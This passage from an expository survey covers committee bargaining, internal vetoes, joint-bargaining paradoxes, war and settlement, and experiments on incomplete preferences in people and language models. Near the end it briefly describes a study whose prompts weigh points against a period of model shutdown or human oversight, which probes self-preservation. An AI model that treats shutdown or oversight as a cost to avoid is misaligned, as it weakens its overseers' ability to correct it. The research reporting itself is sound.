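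1. Let x be the share the alliance gets when it makes the proposal, and y the share it gets when the outsider does.
2. On its turn, the outsider has to offer just enough to stop the alliance from waiting. Under unanimity, it needs the consent of the most patient member, so y = 0.9x. Under majority rule, the other two members are enough, so y = 0.8x.
3. On its turn, the alliance has to leave the outsider as much as waiting would be worth to it, so 1 − x = 0.8(1 − y).
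4. Solving these equations gives x = 0.71 and y = 0.64 under unanimity, and x = 0.56 and y = 0.44 under majority rule.

The least patient member benefits most from the patient one's veto. Negotiating alone, that member would get only 0.33 when making the first proposal. The patient member never has to refuse an offer, because the outsider concedes in advance. This advantage depends on the outsider knowing how patient the members are. A later paper, *Alliances and negotiations* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009), finds that if the outsider is unsure of the members' relative strengths, unanimity can lead to delays and worse outcomes for the alliance. Even so, no other rule gives the alliance the best outcome it can get under unanimity.

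The working-paper version, *Alliances and Negotiations* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2000), also finds that procedures that guarantee members some minimum can lead to worse agreements for them than procedures without that guarantee.

Anesi and Buisseret find another reason groups might bargain hard, which doesn't depend on one member being tougher than the rest. In their model, a group makes offers to an outsider whose cost of agreeing is unknown. Suppose that cost is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A member who values an agreement at 5 prefers to offer 2, because a certain gain of 3 is better than half a chance of gaining 4. A member who values an agreement at 2.5 prefers to offer 1, because half a chance of gaining 1.5 is better than a certain gain of 0.5. If the members knew the outsider's cost, they would all want to offer that amount.

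A low offer today can reveal the cost and so end the dispute before tomorrow's negotiations. A member who might lose tomorrow's vote therefore prefers tougher offers today than she would if bargaining alone. Anesi and Buisseret prove this for every member who isn't certain to control the later offers. Tough offers also make negotiations more likely to fail. To limit this risk, the members gradually give up their influence until one of them makes all the decisions.

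### The joint-bargaining paradox

John Harsanyi noticed that joining forces can also make bargainers worse off. If three parties are dividing a pound and nobody gets anything unless all three agree, Nash's solution gives each of them 1/3. If two of them merge and bargain as one, the solution divides the pound equally between the pair and the outsider, so each member of the pair gets only 1/4. Merging has cut each member's share by a quarter, although their tastes and the amount to be divided are the same.

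The loss comes from counting the pair as one party. If we give the pair twice the outsider's weight, the product becomes x²(1 − x), where x is the pair's share. This is highest at x = 2/3, so each member gets 1/3 again. Nash's symmetry requirement doesn't settle whether we should use this weighting, because it applies to the bargainers and doesn't determine whether the pair counts as one or two. If we allow both weightings and everything in between, the outsider's share under a coarse Nash solution can be anything from 1/3 to 1/2.

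A model of the negotiations gives the weights a concrete meaning. Suppose that in each round a randomly chosen party makes a proposal, everyone has to agree, and a round of delay reduces the value of any agreement to a fraction δ of what it was. If party i expects a share vᵢ, the others have to offer it δvᵢ to stop it from waiting. When party i makes the proposal, it also keeps the 1 − δ that immediate agreement saves. If its chance of proposing is pᵢ, then

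vᵢ = δvᵢ + pᵢ(1 − δ), so vᵢ = pᵢ.

Each party's expected share equals its chance of making the next proposal. Three separate parties each propose a third of the time, but if two of them merge and share a single turn, the third proposes half the time. In his work on the paradox, Juan Vidal-Puga describes the merged pair as losing a "right to talk", and he lets coalition members keep their individual chances to propose.

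The members may also lose their separate vetoes. *United We Vote* (Eguia 2006) examines groups that agree to cast all their votes together. If a change needs everyone's consent and a group decides internally by majority, everyone outside the group benefits from its formation, because they keep their vetoes while the group's members give theirs up. For example, if three members each have an independent 80% chance of liking a proposal, all three would approve it about 51% of the time, but a majority would approve it about 90% of the time. If the group instead decides by unanimity, as a veto committee does, forming it makes no difference, so the committee is no easier to win over than its members would be separately.

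Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. They apply Nash's solution both between and within coalitions, and find that forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, show that several other ways of dividing gains among coalitions give the same answer in bargaining problems, so the result isn't specific to Chae and Heidhues's method.

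### When bargaining together pays

Chae and Heidhues find that a coalition can be profitable when some parties can make deals without the rest. For example, if an employer needs only one of two equally good workers and they negotiate separately, the employer can get them to underbid each other until one accepts almost nothing. Negotiating together prevents this because the employer can't hire either worker without a deal with the pair, and Nash's solution then gives the pair half the gains.

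Joining forces can also help parties that aren't rivals. Chae and Heidhues's *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* shows that when two separate markets each have one buyer and one seller, the two buyers or the two sellers can gain bargaining power by merging. The paper's leading example is cable television, where operators in different areas negotiate with broadcasters over carrying their channels.

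One way this can happen is that each deal makes the members less afraid of losing the other. Suppose each of two cable operators is dividing a pound with its own broadcaster. The broadcasters care only about the expected amount, but an operator's utility from an amount x is √x, so it dislikes risk. Alone, each operator maximises √x × (1 − x) and gets 1/3. Now suppose the operators merge and share everything equally. If one negotiation fails, they still have the income y from the other, so their gain from a deal is proportional to √(x + y) − √y. The product is now

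(√(x + y) − √y) × (1 − x).

When both deals have the same terms, this is highest at about x = 0.46, so each operator gets 0.46 instead of 0.33. They gain because a failed negotiation would no longer leave either of them with nothing, even though neither has become more valuable to its broadcaster. In Harsanyi's example, the pair has no second deal to fall back on, so merging can't help in this way.

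Ray and Vohra (2025) observe that there is still no widely applicable account of how a group would divide the gains when some of the parties could reach a deal without the others. The employer and cable examples are simple because it is clear who can trade with whom. If a committee's members could each make various partial deals with the outsider, the terms would depend on which of those deals they could credibly threaten to make.

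### Whose votes does the outsider need?

The paradox and the Schelling conjecture concern different features of a negotiation. Merging may change how often each side gets to make proposals, while an internal veto changes whose consent the outsider needs. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi (2024) model the need for consent with two countries negotiating a treaty that must then be ratified. In their model, a stricter ratification requirement raises a group's expected total gain and reduces inequality among its members.

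A simpler model than theirs shows why. Suppose five identical members are dividing a pound with an outsider, and a round of delay costs everyone 10% of the value of a deal. A deal needs the consent of the outsider and k of the members. Let V be the group's expected total share, so that each member expects V/5. When the outsider proposes, it buys the k votes it needs at 0.9V/5 each and gives the remaining members nothing. When a member proposes, the outsider has to get 0.9(1 − V), and the group keeps the rest. If each side makes half the proposals, then

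V = ½ × 0.9kV/5 + ½ × (1 − 0.9(1 − V)).

The next table gives the solution for different values of k. It also covers the case where all six people are equally likely to propose, so the group makes five in six proposals.

| Members who must consent | Group's share if it makes half the proposals | Group's share if it makes five in six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
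| 5 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Majority rule hurts the committee because the outsider can leave out two of the five members. That risk worsens each member's prospects if negotiations continue, so members accept smaller shares in return for their votes. If every member has a veto, the outsider has to satisfy them all. But even a fully united group can still lose by bargaining as one party. If the members keep their vetoes but give up their separate turns to propose, their total share falls from 0.83 to 0.50, which is Harsanyi's paradox with five members.

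Unanimity protects these identical members from an outsider who would otherwise win over whichever majority would accept the least, but it doesn't get them more than a single negotiator who makes half the proposals would get. The alliance with a patient member did better because it benefited from its toughest member's patience and all its members shared in the result. If they had to divide money among themselves, the patient member could demand a larger share in return for its consent.

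The size of the group doesn't matter in this model if the fraction of members who must consent stays the same. *Group Bargaining* likewise finds that size doesn't affect a group's expected total, although larger groups are more unequal. It also finds that delegating negotiation lowers the group's expected share and increases inequality, though including more members in the delegation reduces the inequality. This is consistent with Schelling's argument, which depends on the negotiator being unable to make concessions. Members can benefit from a delegate who is tougher than they are, but delegation alone doesn't ensure that.

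*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies negotiations that may break down after a failed round. Under unanimity, members who would get more after a breakdown also get more from the bargaining, so the rule can favour those who already have an advantage. Under any weaker rule, a better fallback can reduce what a member expects to get, because the others would have to offer it more for its vote and can form a majority without it.

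Eraslan and Merlo find that unanimity can lead to more unequal shares than majority rule when some members can propose more valuable deals than others. Suppose one of three members can propose a deal worth 1, while the other two can propose only deals worth 0.5. Each is equally likely to make the next proposal, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5%. Under unanimity, the strong member rejects the smaller deals and waits for its own turn. The other two can never get their own proposals accepted, so the strong member can win their votes without giving them a share. It expects about 0.91, and they expect 0. Under majority rule, the two weaker members can make a deal without the strong one, so they expect about 0.20 each and the strong member about 0.27. The shares are much more equal, but the expected total falls from 0.91 to 0.67 because the members often settle for a smaller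 deal.

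## When do internal vetoes turn a possible settlement into conflict?

Bargainers who fail to agree on terms may end up in court, on strike or at war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they don't settle first, since fighting is costly and some division of the prize would therefore be better for both sides.

In Fearon's example, two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the first side would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is worth p − c₁ to the first side and 1 − p − c₂ to the second, so both do better than fighting if the first side gets a share between p − c₁ and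 p + c₂. This bargaining zone exists whenever the two sides agree on p, neither likes to gamble over the prize, and they can divide the prize as finely as they want.

Fearon treats each state as a single actor. He notes that leaders may also choose war because they benefit from it while others suffer the losses. He thinks this is very important in practice but leaves it aside. In a committee with vetoes, differences in what members gain or lose from war can decide whether there is one.

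### How a veto can close the bargaining zone

Suppose a two-member committee and an outsider will fight over a prize worth 1 unless they settle. Both members value a settlement at the share it gives the committee, but fighting is worth 0.3 to member 1 and 0.5 to member 2. For comparison, consider a single agent who values fighting at 0.4, the average of the two.

| Value of fighting to the outsider | Shares a single agent could settle for | Shares the committee could settle for |
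|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.45 | None |

In the first row, member 2 vetoes any share below 0.5, which still allows a deal and may get the committee better terms. In the second row, the outsider will concede at most 0.45. A single agent could accept that, but member 2 vetoes it, so the two sides fight.

The committee can settle only if the outsider's value for fighting plus the highest value among the committee's members is less than 1. For the single agent, the average value replaces the highest. Larger committees are therefore at greater risk of conflict. If each member has an independent 10% chance of rejecting the available terms, a committee of two rejects them 19% of the time, a committee of five 41% and a committee of ten 65%.

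In Fearon's model, though, a veto alone can't close the zone. Suppose everyone agrees that the committee would win with probability 0.42, and fighting would cost the outsider 0.03, so it values fighting at 0.55. A committee member who bore none of the costs of fighting would value it at 0.42, so both that member and the outsider would accept a settlement that gave the committee 0.44. To value fighting at 0.5, member 2 must either gain something from the fighting itself, as an arms manufacturer might, or be more optimistic about winning.

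One optimistic member with a veto can be enough to prevent a settlement. If both states in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split could satisfy them. If instead one state is a committee in which one member is sure of winning and the other thinks the chances are even, the first member demands $80. The other state also thinks the chances are even and will give up at most $70. An agent who averaged the two members' values would accept $55. Fearon argues that fully rational people with the same information wouldn't disagree about the odds, so the members might avoid this war by first telling each other what they know.

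Side payments are another remedy. If the committee settles for a share of 0.45, member 1 gains 0.15 compared with fighting and member 2 loses 0.05. As with other blocked trades, member 1 can compensate member 2, provided at least a third of the payment reaches member 2. But the outsider gains nothing from settling at 0.45. If the committee takes 0.44 instead, the outsider gains a little, and at least 43% of the payment has to reach member 2.

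Fearon doubts that any issue is indivisible by nature, partly because states can make side payments. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Lotteries can also help. Mafia families have apparently used them to share out construction contracts without fighting. When states can't find an intermediate settlement, Fearon looks for the cause mainly in domestic politics. For example, a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but that would have broken so many conventions that it was unworkable at home.

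Internal vetoes may be one way domestic politics turns a possible settlement into conflict. For example, a government might be able to avoid war by ceding either of two provinces, each the stronghold of one of its two parties. If each party would give up the other's stronghold but vetoes giving up its own, the government can't offer either province, even though the land is easy to divide. It could still offer a lottery between the two provinces if each party would rather take an even chance of losing its stronghold than face a certain war.

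### Starting a conflict and ending one

If the two sides are at peace and the committee already has 0.45, an attack would bring member 2 a gain of 0.05 and member 1 a loss of 0.15. Member 1 therefore vetoes the attack, even though the same committee would reject a settlement of 0.45 if it were already at war.

| Committee's share in peace | Single agent | Committee already at peace | Committee already at war |
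|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Fights | Fights | Fights |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Fights | Stays at peace | Fights |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Chooses peace | Stays at peace | Fights |
| Above 0.5 | Chooses peace | Stays at peace | Makes peace |

Between 0.3 and 0.5, the committee has a preferential gap between peace and war, and it keeps whichever it already has. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) write in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* that an important advantage of unanimity is that every decision improves on the status quo. When the status quo is a war, this guarantee can keep the war going.

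A committee can therefore continue a war that it would no longer start. Suppose both members initially value fighting at 0.5, so they attack instead of accepting a settlement of 0.45. The war then becomes more harmful to member 1, who now values it at 0.3. A single agent with the average value, 0.4, would now accept the settlement, but member 2 still values fighting at 0.5 and vetoes it.

Whether internal vetoes prolong a war depends largely on what happens if the committee decides nothing. If the war continues until every member agrees to stop, its keenest supporter can prolong it. But if the war needs new funds every year and each member has to approve them, its strongest opponent can end it, even though the members' preferences are the same as in the first case.

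Vetoes can also make a promise of peace more credible. One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal it would later want to break. Suppose a settlement gives the committee 0.55 and requires the outsider to disarm, after which an attack would be worth 0.5 to member 1 and 0.7 to member 2. A single agent that valued the attack at the average, 0.6, would attack, so an outsider who expected this wouldn't disarm. The committee would keep the settlement because member 1 would veto the attack. For a similar idea in research on government debt, Konrad and Cusack (2013), in *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately*, cite Stasavage's study of how several veto players affect the credibility of a government's promise to repay, which uses England as its example.

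These conclusions about starting and ending wars follow from the veto rule and invented numbers. They aren't findings about particular wars.

### How an outsider may misread a refusal

Two sides can end up fighting even when there is a settlement both would accept. Fearon's other main explanation for this is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. A committee's preferential gap adds to this problem, because an outsider may mistake it for hard bargaining.

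Suppose fighting is worth 0.4 to the outsider, and it offers the committee 0.45. The committee refuses and says one of its members won't accept less than 0.5. This is true, but a single agent who was bluffing might say the same. If the outsider offers 0.5, it is sure of a deal and keeps 0.5. If it insists on 0.45, it keeps 0.55 if the other side is bluffing, but gets only 0.4 if the other side means it. Insisting is better on average if the outsider is more than two thirds sure the committee is bluffing. If it is wrong, the two sides fight, although any share for the committee between 0.5 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

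The outsider may know that it faces a committee but misjudge the members, as in Manzini and Mariotti's model of delay under unanimity. In the haggling example with the patient member, an outsider that didn't know about that member would offer the alliance 0.44 instead of 0.64, and the alliance would reject the offer.

A member can also refuse in order to mislead. Piazolo (2024), in *The "German Vote" and its consequences*, models a proposer, say France, who seeks votes from two others, Italy and Germany. Only Italy knows how much it likes the proposed law. If both votes are needed, Italy can vote no to suggest that it dislikes the law and needs more compensation. Voting yes shows that Italy needs little compensation, which does Italy no harm if the law passes at once. But if Germany promises its vote and then withholds it, negotiations may resume, and France will offer Italy less. The risk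 that Germany will do this makes Italy less willing to vote yes.

Piazolo finds the same effect when one vote is enough, but for a different reason. In that case, Italy would normally vote yes for fear that France will make a deal with Germany instead. If Germany is unreliable, France can't count on that deal, so Italy has less to fear from voting no.

On two occasions, Germany blocked a European Union law at the last minute after indicating that it would support it. Piazolo attributes Germany's unreliability to disagreement between the parties in its government. So disagreement inside one committee can make other committees harder to bargain with, even if they are united themselves.

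### Better prices and fewer deals

Members may accept a higher risk of failure because their vetoes lead the outsider to ask for less. Konrad and Cusack call the lower demand the strategic effect and the higher risk of failure the efficiency effect. In their model, an outsider has two items that are worthless to it, and each of two members wants one of them. A member's item is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to that member, and only that member knows the value. The outsider names its prices, and the members can only accept or refuse.

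The paper compares three arrangements. In the first, the members decide separately. In the other two, they form a committee that buys both items or neither. Under the second arrangement, each committee member has a veto. Under the third, the members reveal their values to each other, accept if the total value is at least the total price, and share the gain equally through side payments. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas for members whose values are unrelated.

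| Arrangement | Price per item | Chance that nothing is sold | Each member expects | Outsider expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 0.50 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Vetoes | 0.33 | 56% | 0.148 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Side payments | 0.41 | 33% | 0.137 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

When the members decide separately, the outsider sells each item at price q with probability 1 − q, so it maximises 2q(1 − q) and charges 1/2. When each member has a veto, both must accept the price, so the outsider maximises 2q(1 − q)² and charges only 1/3.

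The lower price more than makes up for the lost deals, so each member's expected gain is about 19% higher with vetoes than without them. But the total expected gain falls by about a fifth, and the outsider bears the whole loss. Members can therefore have good reason to adopt a rule that makes negotiations fail more often. The same calculation for a committee of five, which the paper doesn't include, gives a price of 1/6. The committee then buys only 40% of the time, but each member's expected gain is 0.167.

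The results depend on how similar the members' values are. If their values are always equal, vetoes change nothing, because both members accept or both refuse. If their values are exactly opposed, always adding up to 1, vetoes lower the price to 0.25, but each member expects to gain the same 0.125 as with separate decisions. Side payments would then prevent every failure, but the outsider would know that the two items are worth exactly 1 to the committee and would charge that much, leaving the members with nothing.

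When a negotiation fails in this model, the parties lose only the trade. If failure led to a fight, members would be less willing to refuse and the outsider might demand more, so these results don't show that vetoes would benefit a committee under threat of war.

### Delay without misunderstanding

Vetoes can cause delay even when nobody has private information. In an earlier version of *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), people dividing a pound try to commit themselves to a minimum share. Everyone declares a minimum in each round. Each declaration binds with probability ρ and otherwise fails, for example because new facts give the bargainer an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen person then proposes a division. The proposer's own declaration doesn't bind, and under unanimity everyone has to accept.

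Consider three people who value a deal 10% less after each round of delay. In one equilibrium, which always exists, each person demands everything except what the other two would expect to get by waiting. The proposer can meet one of these demands, but not two. If both of the other people's declared demands bind, which happens with probability ρ², the round ends without a deal.

| Chance that a declaration binds | Share each person demands | Chance of no deal in a round | Value lost through delay |
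|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 49% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 81% | 30% |

None of them can gain by acting alone to prevent the delay, because when both declarations bind, a person would have to lower their demand to what they could get anyway by waiting to make a deal possible.

There may also be an equilibrium with more moderate demands and an immediate deal. With n people, it exists only if

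ρ ≥ (1/2)^(1/(n − 2)).

Immediate agreement requires each declaration to hold with a probability of at least 0.5 for three people, 0.79 for five and 0.92 for ten. When a moderate demand fails, the proposer keeps the extra share that the demand would have secured, which tempts others to ask for that share too. Asking for it is worthwhile if it is more likely than not that at least one of the other n − 2 responders' declarations will fail. Such a failure is more likely in larger groups, so they are more prone to delay.

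If a deal needs the consent of all but one person, the delay disappears. A proposer can leave out whoever demands too much, so people compete to be included by lowering their demands. In the 2024 version, Miettinen and Vanberg make the proposer's own declaration binding too, and again find that only the unanimity rule causes delay.

This doesn't show that a committee can avoid delay just by dropping one member's veto. In the model anyone can be left out, whereas a deal between a committee and an outsider always needs the outsider's consent. If every member has a veto and all of them divide the same prize with the outsider, the unanimity result applies directly. If the members decide by majority, the outsider still can't be excluded, and neither version of the model covers that case.

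Miettinen and Vanberg have in mind organisations such as NATO, where all existing members must approve a new one. When Finland and Sweden sought to join, experts interpreted the Turkish president's public objections as an attempt to win concessions. The time between meetings also matters. If rounds follow very quickly, declarations almost always hold for a single round, so one equilibrium has immediate agreement, though another has delay. The European Union's summits and the annual climate conferences are much further apart.

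### Unanimity in the laboratory

In experiments, unanimity causes more failures than we would expect from these models of fully informed bargainers. Miller and colleagues recruited 240 students in Bilbao to divide 100 tokens in groups of three. Half of them needed a majority to agree, and the other half needed unanimity. Each student played 30 games and was paid for one chosen at random. If a proposal failed, negotiations broke down with probability 1/3, in which case each person received a fallback amount known to everyone. In theory, the first proposal should always pass under either rule.

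| Fallback amounts | First proposals that passed, majority | First proposals that passed, unanimity | Eventual breakdown, majority | Eventual breakdown, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 46% | 9% | 28% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 78% | 30% | 9% | 44% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 79% | 38% | 8% | 35% |

The last two columns estimate how often negotiations would end without a deal if proposals in later rounds passed at the same rate as first proposals. Differing fallbacks made agreement even less likely under unanimity but hardly affected it under majority rule.

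When everyone's fallback was 20, the most common proposal under unanimity gave 40 tokens to the proposer and 30 to each of the others. This split was close to the theoretical prediction of 42, 29 and 29, but it passed only 38% of the time. A split of 36, 32 and 32 passed 57% of the time, and an almost equal split of 34, 33 and 33 passed 85% of the time. Some people seem to have refused at their own expense, since those with a fallback of 0 who cast the only vote against a proposal lost substantially by doing so on average.

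Miller and colleagues suggest that people make more mistakes when they lose less by making them. Under majority rule, an offer of half the tokens is worth about 22 tokens more than the person could expect from further bargaining. Under unanimity, an equal split is worth only about 7 tokens more, so someone who refuses it gives up less.

Two earlier experiments without fallback amounts found a smaller difference. First proposals passed 87% and 88% of the time under majority rule, compared with 70% and 74% under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, report that unanimity causes extra delay both because more people have to agree and because individuals are more likely to reject an offer when they have a veto. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* finds that first proposals also fail more often in larger groups. Letting people communicate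 may help. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Tergiman in which it eliminated costly delays under unanimity.

More agreement isn't always better, because under majority rule two of three people can divide everything and leave the third with less than their fallback. Miller and colleagues show that a majority may even accept a deal when the three would have more in total if negotiations broke down. In a conflict, majority rule would make it easier for a committee to make peace, but also easier to attack over a member's objection.

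The participants in these experiments bargain among themselves, whereas *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) studies a situation closer to a committee facing an outsider. A proposer tries to buy votes from two other people, each of whom has a fallback that the others don't know. The proposer needs one vote under majority rule and both under unanimity. There are two rounds, and negotiations may break down between them.

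Under unanimity, a voter might refuse a good offer to make their fallback seem higher than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter's fallback could be 10 or 45, and a voter with a fallback of 10 is offered 25. If they refuse, the proposer may conclude that their fallback is 45 and offer 45 in the second round. If negotiations have a 5/6 chance of continuing, refusing is worth 5/6 × 45 + 1/6 × 10 ≈ 39 on average. If the chance is only 1/6, refusing is worth about 16, and the voter should accept. Under majority rule, refusing is riskier because the proposer can turn to the other voter.

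Piazolo and Vanberg find that agreement is less likely under unanimity than under majority rule, and that voters under unanimity do respond to the incentive to refuse an offer in the hope of a better one. So a veto can prevent a deal even when its holder would gain from accepting. Behaviour under majority rule only partly matched their predictions.

### Threats against a committee

Vetoes also affect how a committee responds to threats. What follows is inference from the veto rule, not a published result.

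Suppose an outsider threatens to destroy something worth 4 to member 2 unless member 1 hands over something worth 1. A weighted-sum committee with equal weights complies, because it would rather lose 1 than 4. A veto committee refuses, because member 1 loses 1 by complying and nothing by refusing.

Whether a veto deters a threat depends on what the outsider knows. An outsider that knows about the veto and would gain nothing from carrying out the threat has no reason to make it. If it would profit from carrying out the threat, even a visible veto may not deter it. Now suppose the outsider can't tell a veto committee from a single agent, and always carries out its threats to protect its reputation. If it gains 1 from a payment and loses 0.5 by carrying out the threat, it will make the threat whenever it thinks the chance of payment is above 1/3. Against a veto committee, it then carries out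 the threat, and member 2 loses 4 so that member 1 can keep 1.

Members therefore have a reason to publicise their vetoes, but an agent without internal vetoes might claim to have them. A written constitution or a public ratification vote would be more convincing than the agent's own word.

An outsider who knows about the vetoes can also choose a different target. If the outsider threatens member 1 with a loss of 2, member 1 will give up 1 to avoid it, and member 2 has no reason to object. The vetoes therefore protect the committee only when some member would lose more by giving in than it would if the threat were carried out.

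Side payments weaken even this protection. In the original example, member 2 would give up to 4 to avoid the loss, and member 1 needs only 1 in compensation. The committee can therefore pay the outsider if at least a quarter of what member 2 gives up reaches member 1. The members can't easily allow side payments for settlements and forbid them for threats, because the two can be hard to tell apart. When the committee settles for 0.45 to avoid a war, it is also conceding to an outsider who could fight.

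The committee's own threats are also weaker. Suppose it has 0.45 of the prize in peacetime and the outsider, who values fighting at 0.55, seizes 0.1. A single agent who values fighting at 0.4 would fight back, since it has only 0.35 left. But member 1 values fighting at 0.3 and vetoes retaliation, so the outsider can keep taking more until the committee has only 0.3.

Both members would do better if they agreed in advance to fight whenever their share fell below 0.4. The outsider would then leave them 0.4, because it does better keeping 0.6 in peace than fighting. Member 1, who likes fighting least, would get 0.4 instead of 0.3 by giving up its veto over retaliation. But the agreement has to be binding and the outsider has to know about it, because if the outsider took more anyway, member 1 would again prefer to give way.

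## Do people and AI systems behave like committees?

Vetoes can affect a negotiation only if an agent has gaps in its preferences. Side payments and internal contracts also require parts that can make deals. Researchers can look for gaps by testing how people or machines choose between options that are hard to compare. These experiments reveal much less about negotiating parts, except in systems built from several agents.

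### People who avoid choosing

A single choice can't show whether someone is indifferent between two options or can't compare them, so the experiment in *Are preferences incomplete?* lets people choose among menus of lotteries. People who can't yet compare the lotteries have a reason to want a menu that keeps several available.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent between the lotteries has no reason to pay. They conclude that people's preferences are significantly incomplete. But someone who can rank the lotteries now might also pay because they expect to feel differently later.

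Another approach uses people's willingness to leave a choice to chance. Suppose someone can choose a bet with a known chance of winning, a bet on the same prize with unknown odds, or a coin toss between the two. Someone who is indifferent between the bets when the known chance is 40% should stop choosing the coin toss when it rises to 41%, but someone with a preferential gap may keep choosing it from 30% to 50%.

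Tossing over a wide range doesn't prove that there is a gap, because a committee that uses the product rule has complete preferences and still prefers some coin tosses to either of their outcomes. We can rule out this explanation by assuming Certainty Independence, which applies the Independence axiom only to mixtures with bets whose odds are known. The value of a toss between the uncertain bet and the known one then lies between the values of the two bets, so the toss is never the best choice for someone who prefers one of them.

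In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their participants made choices that don't fit complete preferences with Certainty Independence. A second experiment tested whether these people had incomplete preferences or complete preferences that violate Certainty Independence. About half the participants made choices that fit a variant of Bewley's model of vetoes by probability distributions. In this variant, less plausible distributions veto only options with larger losses. The paper also rules out mistakes, distorted probabilities, and indifference that isn't transitive (as with the lumps of sugar) as explanations.

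*Difficult Decisions* tests for incomplete preferences experimentally without assuming a particular model of them. It derives limits on what people could choose under very general kinds of complete preferences, and rewards participants for choosing honestly. Choices that don't fit the standard theory, in which people maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, usually fall outside these wider limits too. People who show signs of incompleteness also tend to randomise deliberately.

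*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* estimates participants' preferences from how they rank lotteries. Their payment depends on what the estimates predict they would choose in questions they never face, so a made-up ranking could cost them money. About 40% of participants express some incompleteness, but not often. Incompleteness is about as common among people with precise beliefs as among those with vague ones, and it also appears when the odds are known. This suggests that it comes more from unsettled tastes than from unsettled beliefs. If we describe these people as committees, the members should differ mainly in what they want.

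These experiments give fairly good evidence that many people have gaps in their preferences, at least between lotteries, but no evidence that people have parts that negotiate. A committee might pay to postpone a choice so that its members have time to agree, but a single person might also pay for time to think. People who toss a coin behave differently from Wentworth's committee, which keeps what it has. The experiments don't settle whether tossing a coin or keeping the status quo is more typical, because a person offered two new lotteries may have no status quo to keep. Thornley counts such cases as a drawback of any theory in which agents with gaps stick to the status quo.

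### Language models that have to answer

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each question in both orders. They then looked for a noisy utility function that fits the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

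Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 1/2 when the averages are equal, and approaches 1 as x's average pulls ahead.

Utility functions fit larger models better. In the largest ones, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, which is some evidence about how the models choose as well as what they choose. But it doesn't rule out a committee that uses a weighted sum of its members' utilities, since that also gives each outcome a single number.

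The study is much weaker evidence against gaps. Mazeika and colleagues note that an agent might leave some pairs unranked, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report this. They measure completeness by how confidently a model chooses across different versions of a question. Two later papers, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), use other measures:

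| Paper | What counts towards completeness |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choosing confidently, whatever the wording or order |
| *Sparks of Rationality* | Answering consistently when the two options swap places |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Giving an answer that is on the menu |

A model with a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album could score well on all three measures by always picking the egg.

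Forced choices could still reveal a gap if researchers made small improvements to the options. Suppose a model splits evenly between the egg and the album, and still splits almost evenly when either comes with an extra dollar, but reliably prefers each item with a dollar to the same item alone. No averages and spreads fit all these choices. The spreads must be small compared with the value of a dollar to explain the reliable preferences, but then an extra dollar would also settle the choice between the egg and the album.

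The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) come closer to this test. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown or human oversight, whose length is rated from 0 to 10. Varying the points as well as the length would show whether a small improvement determines which option the model picks.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the idea that a model's answers come from one noisy ranking. They had seven models compare every pair from lists of 50 items in each of four tasks, and varied the wording, the order and the labels. The tasks covered jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill.

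If noise affects every item in the same way, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this condition than such noise can explain, even when they held the wording and order fixed.

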